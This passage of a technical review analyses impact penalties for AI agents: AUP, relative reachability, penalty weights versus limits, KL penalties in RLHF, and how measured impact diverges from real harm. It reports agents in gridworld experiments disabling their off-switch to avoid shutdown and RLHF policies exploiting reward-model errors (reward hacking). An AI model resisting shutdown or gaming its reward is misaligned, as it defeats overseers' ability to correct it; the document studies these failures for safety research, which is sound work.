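Both of Overman and Bayati's formulas divide by measured impact, so neither gives a finite weight if a harmful action has a measured impact of zero. If such an action also has more task value than any other action, no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

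In the AUP gridworld where the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner, Turner and colleagues found that side effects began to appear at small values of λ. At any λ above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. Ending the episode removes all the auxiliary reward the agent could have attained, so PENALTY equals SCALE and reaching the goal has a measured impact of exactly 1. The goal is also worth 1, so the total for reaching it is 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1.

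### When no weight works

For a modest plan m and a harmful plan h, the safe and useful range exists only if its lower end is below its upper end:

(u_h − u_m) / (I_h − I_m) < u_m / I_m

This simplifies to u_h/I_h < u_m/I_m, which means the modest plan must produce more task value per unit of measured impact than the harmful plan. In the example, the modest plan produces 8 per unit and the harmful plan produces 1.54.

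Suppose the modest plan's measured impact were 6 instead of 1. It would then earn only 1.33 in reward per unit of measured impact. The harmful plan would score highest at penalty weights below 1.54, and doing nothing would score highest above that, so the agent would never choose the modest plan. As the designers lowered the weight, the agent would switch directly from doing nothing to causing harm.

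Armstrong and Levinstein thought this might often happen with a powerful AI. People might report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had acted, and this could affect economic policy or later AI development. Any useful action would then have a large impact, and there would be "no safe range" for the weight.

Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments, where even an ordinary movement can greatly change the future. Suppose this adds the same amount c to the measured impact of every plan except doing nothing. The modest and harmful plans still differ in impact by 12, so the lower end of the range stays at 1, but the upper end falls to 8/(1 + c). When c reaches 7, the upper end is also 1 and the range disappears. The measure still ranks the plans correctly, but the harmful plan's impact is no longer large enough relative to the modest plan's.

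### How the best plan changes with the weight

Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2020), proved several results in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* about how an agent's best plan changes as designers relax the penalty. Turner writes the agent's total as u − I/R, where R is an exchange rate between impact and utility, so λ = 1/R. A larger R means a weaker penalty, although one sentence in the post has this reversed, apparently by mistake. In the example, doing nothing is best when R is below 1/8, the modest plan is best when R is between 1/8 and 1, and the harmful plan is best when R is above 1.

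Each plan is best on at most one interval of weights. Plotted against the weight λ, a plan's total is a straight line that starts at its task value u and falls by its measured impact I for every unit of λ. The best plan at a given weight has the highest line there. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a line that has dropped below a flatter one never rises above it again. As the weight falls, the agent therefore switches to plans with higher task value and measured impact, without returning to an earlier one.

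The reward gained per extra unit of impact also falls as impact rises. TurnTrout illustrates this with a choice of jobs, in which hours of work stand for impact. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four hours. Someone who values an hour at $10 comes out $10 ahead by mowing and only $5 ahead with the route. The route averages $11.25 an hour, but its three extra hours add only $25, or about $8.33 an hour. A third job, tending a garden for $15 an hour, is never best, because mowing pays more for the same time.

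In the three-plan example, the first unit of impact adds 8 units of task value, and each of the next 12 adds one. Returns fall this way because the agent skips any plan that adds less value per unit of impact than the next plan would, as it skips the modest plan when that plan has an impact of 6. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on any law of diminishing returns in the world.

A strong enough penalty makes the agent choose among the plans with the least impact, however much score it gives up. In TurnTrout's example, the agent prefers a plan with a score of 0 and an impact of 0.99 to one with a score of a billion and an impact of 1. By the two-plan rule, this preference requires a penalty weight above 100 billion.

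At the other extreme, if the penalty is weak enough, the agent chooses the plan with the most task value, just as it would with no penalty. This can happen even when the weight isn't close to zero. At λ = 0.5 in the example, the penalty subtracts 6.5 from the harmful plan's 20 units, and the agent still chooses that plan. Designers who looked only at the size of the penalty could easily think it was working.

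### A hard limit on impact

Designers could instead rule out every plan whose measured impact is above some limit, and let the agent choose the remaining plan with the most task value. In the example, a limit below 1 leaves only doing nothing, and any limit from 1 to just below 13 selects the modest plan, whatever the task values are, as long as the modest plan is worth more than doing nothing. If the harmful plan were worth 20,000, the same limits would still exclude it. A penalty would need a weight of at least 1,666 to make the modest plan score as well as the harmful one, but the agent gives up the modest plan once the weight reaches 8, so no weight would select it.

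A limit on impact can also select plans that no penalty would. In the earlier case where the modest plan has an impact of 6, any limit from 6 to just below 13 selects it, although no penalty weight makes it the best plan. TurnTrout proved that every plan that is best under some penalty is also best under some limit, and that the reverse doesn't hold.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain why in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks to meet fixed requirements. If the available options are plotted on a graph of task value against impact, a penalty with a fixed weight can select only those that would touch a string stretched around all of them. The string runs straight from doing nothing to the harmful plan, and at an impact of 6 it is at a task value of 9.2. The modest plan has a task value of 8 at that impact, so it lies below the string and no fixed weight can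 select it.

In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights covering six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more but reduced accuracy. A finer search might have found a weight that brought the average to 70%. A weight sets the rate at which one goal is traded for another, and designers learn what level it leads to only by trying it. On accountability, Ramirez and colleagues add that raising a stated limit visibly changes the requirement, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning.

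*OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in optimisation models written by AI, and one of the errors it lists is replacing a limit with a penalty. In its example, the stock in a chemical plant's tank must never fall below a safety level. If the model only penalises a shortfall and the penalty's weight is too small, the best production plan may be to save money by letting the stock fall below that level.

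One argument for a penalty is that a ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from making an omelette, since breaking eggs can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues accept that rigid rules work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but this is seldom true of side effects in general. Turner and colleagues also point out that designers would have to specify every constraint in advance.

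The omelette example is a strong objection to an all-or-nothing rule but a weaker one to a limit on a graded measure. If RR gives a broken egg a small impact, designers can set the limit high enough to allow it. But they would have to know how much impact the task needs, and a limit that allows a dozen broken eggs may also allow a broken vase.

The more serious weakness of a limit is that the agent has no reason to be careful below it. Suppose the example also includes a careless version of the modest plan, with a task value of 8.1 and an impact of 5. Under a limit of at least 5 but below 13, the agent chooses the careless version to gain 0.1. With a penalty, it would do so only at weights below 0.1/4 = 0.025, far below the safe and useful range. TurnTrout's version of the limit breaks ties in favour of the plan with less impact, but that doesn't help when the careless plan is even slightly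 better at the task.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a similar example with an agent that can shorten its route by crossing an unsafe region. Under either a penalty or a limit above zero, the agent spends some time there. It stays out if the limit is zero, or if it minimises risk first and uses route length only to break ties. But if either of these last two rules were applied to impact in the three-plan example, the agent would do nothing.

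A limit must also apply to each plan the agent might carry out, not just to the average. Suppose the agent can choose between plans at random and the limit is 5 on *expected* impact. It could then choose the harmful plan with probability one third and the modest plan otherwise. Its expected impact would be exactly 5, which is within the limit, and its expected task value would be 12, which is higher than that of the modest plan alone.

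An intermediate form penalises only the part of the impact above a limit. *Multi-Period Trading via Convex Optimization* (2017), a work on managing investments, calls this a soft constraint and notes that the limit holds exactly once the weight is large enough. With a limit of 5 in the three-plan example, the modest plan incurs no penalty and the harmful plan is penalised for 8 units. The modest plan is best at every weight above 12/8 = 1.5, and no weight is large enough to make the agent stop working. But the designers still have to choose the limit, and the agent still has no reason to be careful below it.

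Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and limits for requirements that nobody may trade away. They think a penalty may suit a quantity that is only a proxy for what people care about and has no clear threshold. Impact measures fit that description, but avoiding a catastrophe is a clear requirement. It seems reasonable to combine the two, using a penalty to discourage ordinary breakages and a limit to exclude plans whose measured impact is far greater than the task could need.

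### A plan of enormous utility

In a comment on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson argued that a constraint on impact would be better than a scaling factor. Hobson imagined that the AI finds a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, probably by taking over the universe and then doing something of very high utility. Hobson didn't want the AI to carry out this plan. To make the plan worse than doing nothing, the penalty would need a weight of at least about 10⁹⁵⁰, and no ordinary task would be worth doing at that weight.

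TurnTrout replied that utility in the post is bounded between 0 and 1. Hobson's plan could then gain at most 1 over doing nothing, and a weight of 10⁻⁵⁰ would be enough to cancel that gain. TurnTrout also wrote that there are "good theoretical reasons not to use constraints", apart from the computational ones, but didn't give them. TurnTrout conceded that the condition for a safe margin is simpler for a limit than for a penalty.

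The post concentrates on penalties because they capture diminishing returns and because they tend to put catastrophes further along the scale as designers increase R. The second reason depends on how much the harmful plan adds to the task. In the three-plan example, the largest safe limit is almost 13 times the smallest useful one, while the largest penalty weight that is both safe and useful is only 8 times the smallest. If the harmful plan were worth 10 instead of 20, the range of weights would run from 1/6 to 8, a factor of 48, and the range of limits would stay the same.

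How designers bound utility matters for the same reason. Dividing every utility by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would put Hobson's plan at 1, but it would shrink the value of every ordinary plan by the same factor, and the agent would still have no useful reason to prefer an ordinary plan. A cap reduces only the extreme plan's value. Armstrong and Levinstein had already proposed a bounded task utility to stop an AI from accepting a large penalty in exchange for a large gain, adding that the AI should be able to get close to the maximum fairly easily. In the three-plan example, a cap of 10 lowers the threshold weight from 1 to 1/6, while a cap of 20 changes nothing.

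## What happens to a fixed penalty as the task reward grows?

The penalty weight converts impact into units of task reward, so a weight that works for one size of reward may fail for another. Turner and colleagues proved how the two must move together in AUP. If designers multiply the task reward by a positive number c, they must also multiply λ by c to leave the best policy unchanged. After both changes, the agent's reward for a step is

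c · r(s, a) − c · λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s) = c · r_AUP(s, a)

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest total. The same argument works for any penalty equal to a weight times a measured impact.

Multiplying the task reward by c while keeping λ fixed therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by c. In the three-plan example, the safe and useful range ran from λ = 1 to λ = 8. If all the task values become ten times larger, the range runs from 10 to 80, and λ = 5 no longer excludes the harmful plan.

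| Plan | Measured impact | Original task value | Total at λ = 5 | Tenfold task value | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modest plan | 1 | 8 | 3 | 80 | 75 | 30 |
| Harmful plan | 13 | 20 | −45 | 200 | 135 | −450 |

With λ fixed at 5, the agent chooses the modest plan when the multiplier is between 5/8 and 5. Below 5/8 it does nothing, which the designers would notice. Above 5 it switches to the harmful plan, and the designers see the task reward go up.

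A multiplier of this size can come from a change of units, such as recording profit in cents rather than dollars, which multiplies the reward by 100. It can also come from a higher price for whatever the agent produces, or from a longer run if the agent earns reward at every step but incurs the penalty only once. A more capable agent might increase its reward by finding new plans, but none of these changes requires that.

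Dividing by SCALE removes the arbitrary units of AUP's auxiliary rewards, but the formula doesn't rescale the task reward. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent stopped reaching the goal at weights above 1 because the goal was worth 1. If the goal had been worth 10, the limit would have been 10. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 50, so a weight of 0.67 in Turner and colleagues' experiments corresponds to 33.5 in theirs, before accounting for differences between the impact measures.

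Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards can also weaken the penalty. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards would add 10 to every Q-value. PENALTY depends only on differences between Q-values, so it would stay at 9.9, but SCALE would rise from 18.1 to 38.1. The measured impact of the short cut would fall from 0.547 to 0.260. Designers can avoid this by setting SCALE to the PENALTY of some mild action, which the added constant doesn't change.

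### Penalties with a ceiling

Some measures have a maximum value, however much damage the agent does. RR averages losses in reachability, each between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 1. The impact of 13 in the three-plan example could not come from a single RR comparison.

AUP limits the penalty for an action that only reduces the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. If those rewards are never negative, no Q-value can fall below zero, so the action can lower the total of the Q-values by at most SCALE. Its measured impact is therefore at most 1, and its penalty is at most λ.

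Gains have no such limit. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step that the agent is switched on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent will be shut down after one more step, doing nothing is worth 1 and disabling the switch is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, so the measured impact of disabling it is 249. AUP can therefore penalize gaining power very heavily, but its penalty for destroying things is limited.

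The limit matters because the reward for a destructive action may continue for a long time. Take the extreme case of an action that removes all of the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals but improves its task reward by a small amount δ at every step from then on. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.67 once. With the stepwise baseline, the damage is part of the baseline from the next step, so assume that the later steps go unpenalised. The extra reward is worth

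δ + 0.996 δ + 0.996² δ + … = 250 δ

The action gains more reward than it loses to the penalty if δ is above 0.67/250, or about 0.0027. Over 20 steps, the maximum length of the gridworld episodes, δ would have to exceed about 0.035. For an endless task, the threshold is λ(1 − γ), so the same penalty weight protects less as the agent values future reward more.

With an inaction baseline, the agent would incur the penalty for the damage at every step, so the extra reward would have to exceed 0.67 per step rather than 0.0027 to outweigh it. But that repeated penalty also causes offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting, but if the agent has a long future, a small extra reward per step is enough to outweigh the penalty for permanent damage.

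Designers can respond to a uniform rise in reward by raising λ, but the ceiling on measured impact limits how much this helps when the harmful plan's reward rises faster than the modest plan's. If the modest plan's measured impact is 0.05 and the harmful plan's is at the maximum of 1, no value of λ works once the harmful plan's reward is more than 20 times the modest plan's, because the harmful plan then earns more reward per unit of measured impact.

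### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability is at its maximum after any irreversible step. Krakovna and colleagues tested the consequences in the Box gridworld, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where the box is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

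Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense that the agent can't get back to the exact starting state. Even if it returns the box to its old place, it ends up on the other side of the box. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases. The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move, so the extra moves on the safer route gave that route a lower total reward.

The safe route scores 1 and the corner scores 0. Agents with the unreachability penalty scored 0 under all three baselines, even at the best of the eight weights. An agent with no penalty also scored 0, while agents with RR or attainable utility scored close to 1. The worse push adds no measured impact under the unreachability penalty, so by the two-plan rule no weight is high enough to make the agent prefer the safe route.

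RR passes this test because pushing the box into the corner puts many more states out of reach. But RR can also become insensitive to further damage. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that the robot can break but not mend, and calculate reachability without discounting. Any given vase is whole in half of the possible states, so breaking one puts half of those states out of reach and gives an RR of 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises it to 0.75, and after ten it is about 0.999. The other 90 vases together can add less than 0.001, so the penalty then gives the agent almost no reason to spare them.

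AUP behaves differently if designers supply one auxiliary reward for each vase. Breaking the first vase has a measured impact of about 0.01. SCALE shrinks as the vases break, so each later one adds more, and breaking all 100 one at a time has a total measured impact of about 5.2. Knocking over the whole shelf in a single action has a measured impact of about 1, because the ceiling applies to each step. The robot therefore loses about a fifth as much reward for breaking all the vases at once as for breaking them one at a time.

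### Limiting the task reward

Designers can cap the task reward to keep it from outgrowing the penalty, as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. In the three-plan example, suppose the designers cap task value at 20 and the original values then become ten times larger. The modest and harmful plans would both have a task value of 20. At λ = 5, the modest plan's total would be 15 and the harmful plan's −45. With this cap and weight, the agent would choose the modest plan for every multiplier above 1.

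The cap has to stay at 20 in the units that λ refers to. If someone converts the reward from dollars to cents and converts the cap as well, the protection disappears. A cap on the reward for each step is also much weaker than a cap on the total. At a discount factor of 0.996, an agent that can earn at most 1 per step can still collect a discounted total of up to 250.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines a bounded task reward with a version of AUP. The agent has five objectives, weighted so that four safety objectives, including low impact, take priority over the task. The task reward lies between −B and B, so the task rewards for two actions can differ by at most 2B. If c is the smallest measured impact that the penalty must rule out, the weight on impact has to be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 10, that means more than 40 times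 if c = 0.5 and more than 2,000 times if c = 0.01. Because the task reward is bounded, a large enough weight exists, but the designers need to know c to choose it, and it has to grow in proportion to B.

That condition is for a single decision. For a sequence of decisions, Nayebi's theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the task weight. The margin for impact is at most the impact weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than M/4. The requirement can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/4, so γ must be below 1/9. With a discount factor that low, rewards beyond the agent's next step count for very little. Enlarging the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests, would not meet the theorem's condition, because M grows with the weights.

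A cap can also remove information that the agent needs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. Much of the profit depends on a few very large gains and losses, and an agent with capped rewards would have no reason to consider their full size. In other tasks, a cap removes little useful information. Researchers training agents on Atari games, for example, routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

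A cap also doesn't correct a task reward that favours the wrong outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that maximises a fixed and imperfect reward for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The result applies to both bounded and unbounded rewards. Their model has no impact penalty, so it doesn't show that a capped reward and a penalty would fail together, but it does mean that the penalty would have to prevent the catastrophe. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities, and prove that the right limit gives outcomes that are valuable as well as safe.

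### KL penalties in language models

Developers of language models have much more practical experience with a similar penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

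KL(π, π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model does. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026. It has the same form as an impact penalty, with the original model as the baseline, but it isn't one because it compares the model's choices of words rather than states of the world.

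A KL penalty has the same problem with rescaling. The best policy under this penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where π₀(y) is the response's probability under the original model, r(y) is its score, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give two responses, and one scores 1 point higher. At β = 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 2.7 times as often as the other. If all the scores become ten times larger and β stays the same, it gives that response about 22,000 times as often.

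Kwa and colleagues found a further problem when the original model's rewards have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. They proved that there are then policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

For example, suppose the original model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces rewards above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. As t grows, the policy changes its behaviour less often, but the rewards when it does are large enough to make up for it. If the reward had an exponential tail instead, with an average of 1, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

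If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the policy may be no more useful than the original model, despite its enormous reward. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they also proved that if true quality and the errors are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. They think independence probably fails in practice.

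The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2024 appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token strings that one of the models would score unusually highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem shows that bad policies with a small penalty can exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this failure. However, the bound has to apply to each response. If it applies only to the average, a policy can reach it through a few extreme scores and then gain only by moving closer to the original model.

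### Later work on KL penalties

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards directly. With a small model, Gemma2-2B, either raising the KL weight or lowering the ceiling on the reward reduced the reward model's score and improved the responses, as judged by another language model. They then compared several ways of transforming the reward. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the model it started from, corrected for response length.

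| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| S-shaped curve centred on the original model's score | 70.8% |

Clipping also limits the reward but failed, so a bound alone isn't enough. Clipping probably failed partly because its limits follow the mean and can rise along with the scores. The S-shaped curve has a fixed upper limit of 1 and flattens gradually as it nears that limit. Fu and colleagues found that the curve did little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly prevented the later collapse, and this benefit was less evident with another model, Qwen3-4B. They attribute part of the benefit to more stable estimates of future reward, so the experiment doesn't isolate the balance between reward and penalty.

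Another approach is to penalize rare, extreme changes more heavily. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, which raises the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) to a power before averaging. In the example above, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 as the policy concentrated on rarer rewards, while the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from about 11.5 to 18.4. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails.

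Common reward models seem to have light tails on ordinary prompts, so the first experiment created heavy tails by raising the scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. It trained a model on these scores and used a stronger reward model to check the results. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training scores kept rising. With Rényi penalties, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then levelled off. A second experiment, in which the model exploited weaknesses in the reward model itself, gave a similar pattern.

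These results favour the Rényi penalty, but the comparison isn't quite even. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence. The models with Rényi penalties therefore had a stronger penalty for the same change in behaviour. Some of the improvement could come from the stronger penalty rather than from the different treatment of rare responses.

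Not every alternative to KL helps. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses training on problems with checkable answers, where a model can come to rely on too few strategies. It finds that the usual KL penalty fails and that reversing the roles of the two models leaves the penalty vulnerable to excessive rewards. It also finds that Jensen–Shannon divergence, which like RR has a ceiling (log 2, or about 0.69), is extremely vulnerable to them.

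Other researchers have focused on the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge", because it limits how far a model can follow a faulty reward but doesn't correct the fault. It also cites large training runs that succeeded without a KL penalty, including one that used rewards calculated by fixed rules. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests a pessimistic reward model, designed to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. Training with an ordinary reward model went much better with a KL penalty, but training with the pessimistic one went better without the penalty, which had been keeping the language model away from good responses.

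## How does the measured impact come apart from the real one?

Changing the penalty weight cannot correct an impact measure that gives the wrong number. A measure can miss an effect because it arrives late or counts as a gain. The formula may also ignore whether a change is harmful, and an agent that has to estimate its impact may do so badly.

### An off-switch that costs 1 instead of 250

In Turner and colleagues' example of a delayed effect, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch in one of its first two steps. With the same auxiliary reward and discount factor as in the earlier shutdown example, staying on permanently is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 and being off is worth 0. Designers would therefore expect AUP's PENALTY for disabling the switch to be about 250.

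The basic formula compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for a single step. Its Q-value for doing nothing assumes that the agent then follows the best policy for the auxiliary reward, and the best way to stay on is to disable the switch at the next step. Turner and colleagues put this Q-value at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, which gives

PENALTY = 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1

Even a PENALTY of 1 may be too high. The agent is still on while it waits, so a strict reading of the auxiliary reward gives 250 for both choices and a PENALTY of 0. At the second step, the agent can't wait any longer because doing nothing leads to shutdown, and the PENALTY for the same action is 249. The agent avoids nearly all of that PENALTY by acting one step earlier.

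Inaction rollouts fix this by extending the period of doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compare two simulated futures at step nine. In one, the agent disables the switch and then waits, so the agent stays on and can collect 250. In the other, it only waits, so the agent is off and can collect nothing. The PENALTY is therefore now 250.

Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Correction, where the agent must disable the switch before it can reach a goal that gives a reward of 1. As in the crate gridworld, the penalty for reaching the goal is λ. Without rollouts, disabling the switch adds almost no penalty, so the agent's total is about 1 − λ and it should disable the switch at any λ below 1. As predicted, the AUP agent without rollouts left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. At that weight, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward, so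 the agent has no reason to disable the switch. With rollouts, disabling the switch adds a penalty of roughly another λ, so the total is about 1 − 2λ, which is negative at the default λ of 0.67.

### How far ahead to look

A comparison at a single late step can still miss what happens afterwards. Suppose a vase will fall off a conveyor belt and break at step 12. At step 9, an agent that wanted the vase whole could still pick it up, so the auxiliary values have hardly changed and the measure gives little weight to the coming breakage.

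Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures at every step instead, and give step k a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the futures differ by D from step n onwards, the measured difference is

(1 − γ) · (γⁿ + γⁿ⁺¹ + …) · D = γⁿ · D

With γ = 0.99, permanent damage that arrives after two steps counts for 98% of its size. After 100 steps it counts for 37%, and after 500 steps for less than 1%. If each step lasts a second, 500 steps is a little over eight minutes, so pollution that builds up over a year would add almost nothing to the measured impact.

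Rollouts also mismeasure impact when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps, after which the rollout simulates it doing nothing, so it can't take the actions it needs to land. The measured impact includes a fall that would never happen, and the agent loses reward for a safe jump.

With a moving car, the error depends on the length of the rollout. Suppose that doing nothing on a bend leads to a crash after two steps. If the agent steers round the bend and then does nothing, the car crashes at the next bend, seven steps later. A four-step rollout ends with the car intact if the agent steered and wrecked if it did nothing, so a measure that counts gains penalises the agent at every bend for not crashing. A nine-step rollout ends with the car wrecked either way, so the measure doesn't penalise steering, but it doesn't penalise the spilled coffee from the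 earlier example either.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent's side of the comparison could follow a different policy, such as its current one. The jumping agent would then land. But this could penalise the agent repeatedly for one effect. If the agent plans to break a vase at step ten, then at each of the ten steps, continuing with the plan leads to a different future than stopping would, so the agent loses reward for the same vase every time.

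It would also leave the crash in the baseline. Designers could replace "do nothing" with a default policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but Lindner and colleagues say this takes time and isn't always feasible. They consider it an open problem that researchers must solve before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control.

### When a gain costs nothing

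If the measure counts only losses, even a perfect rollout won't make it count disabling the switch, because that is a gain, like hiding in the factory in the earlier example. The agents in Correction differed in whether they counted gains and in how they looked ahead.

| Agent in Correction | Baseline | What counts | Inaction rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | yes | leaves the switch alone |
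| Inaction AUP | inaction | gains and losses | yes | leaves the switch alone |
| Decrease AUP | stepwise inaction | losses only | yes | disables the switch |
| Relative reachability | inaction | losses only | yes | disables the switch |
| AUP without rollouts | stepwise inaction | gains and losses | no | disables the switch |
| Starting-state AUP | starting state | gains and losses | after the agent's action only | disables the switch |
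| No penalty | none | nothing | no | disables the switch |

Starting-state AUP fails because the value of the starting state is calculated on the assumption that the agent will disable the off-switch if that helps the auxiliary goal. An agent that disables the switch ends up close to this value, while one that lets itself be shut down ends up far below it, so the penalty is mainly for accepting shutdown.

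Krakovna and colleagues tested their own agents on the same problem, which they called Survival Incentive. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone under unreachability, but under RR and attainable utility it did so only when the penalty counted gains. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every version of the penalty, which seems to conflict with the result for starting-state AUP. A likely explanation is that the penalty weights differed. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 and kept the best one, while Turner and colleagues used a weight λ of 0.67 and report that the starting-state AUP agent also left the switch alone once λ was above 1.

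Counting gains didn't have the same benefit in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The protection may therefore depend on how the designers represent a shutdown. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the AUP work. Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says that the thesis offers no reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

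An impact penalty that counts improvements as impact can also discourage an agent from making them. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while it does its job. People would want the agent to use it, but the penalty would encourage the agent to leave the air as it was.

### The plant that minimises its waste

The penalty in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant has a more basic fault. It depends only on the mass of the waste, but the AI can choose between reactions that produce harmless waste, such as oxygen, and reactions that produce poison.

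Suppose two reactions each have a production value of 10, but one releases 2 units of poison and the other releases 6 units of oxygen. The poisonous reaction scores higher at every positive penalty weight, so the AI chooses it until the weight reaches 5, when it shuts the plant down. No weight makes the AI choose the oxygen reaction, because the weight only changes how much production the AI will give up to avoid releasing a unit of mass.

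The penalty can even cause the harm. In this version, the harmless reaction is slightly more productive.

| Choice | Production value | Waste | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the plant down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction that releases poison | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 8 | −2 |
| Reaction that releases oxygen | 12 | 6 | 10.5 | 6 | −24 |

With no penalty, or a penalty weight below 0.5, the AI releases oxygen. With a weight between 0.5 and 5, it releases poison. Designers who raised the weight as a precaution would see the mass of waste fall by two thirds and might well consider that a success. A hard limit on mass has the same problem, since any limit from 2 to just below 6 rules out the oxygen and allows the poison.

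RR and AUP don't use mass, but they can make a similar mistake. RR treats all states alike, and it counts the steps needed to reach a state but not what those steps cost. If the agent could restore a river in one very expensive step, RR would treat the damage as nearly undone. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such costs and weighting each state using human feedback. With AUP, designers could choose auxiliary rewards that depend on clean water. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers would then have to specify what matters in every possible state, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

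They also propose asking the designer for feedback when the measured impact is high, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward. A person could then approve the scheme for removing carbon dioxide despite its penalty. This would help less with the chemical plant, where the poison has the smaller measured impact and might never prompt a request for feedback.

### Estimates from random goals

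The examples so far give the agent correct values for its measure. In practice, the agent has to learn these values, and the result depends on which auxiliary rewards the designers choose and how well the agent learns to pursue them.

In the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random auxiliary reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring completely at random for the first 4,000. Five auxiliary rewards were enough, but the discount factor, γ, also mattered. When γ was low, the Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so it received a substantial penalty just for moving. In the grid with the crate, the best value of γ was about 0.996. When γ was closer to 1, the Q-values took more experience to learn and performance fell again.

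Krakovna and colleagues' agents estimated reachability from the moves they had already made, and treated any two states as unconnected until they had seen a route between them. If an agent has never found a way to reach some state, its estimate of that state's reachability is zero both before and after it destroys the route, so the measured loss is zero. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the agent from destroying options it hasn't discovered.

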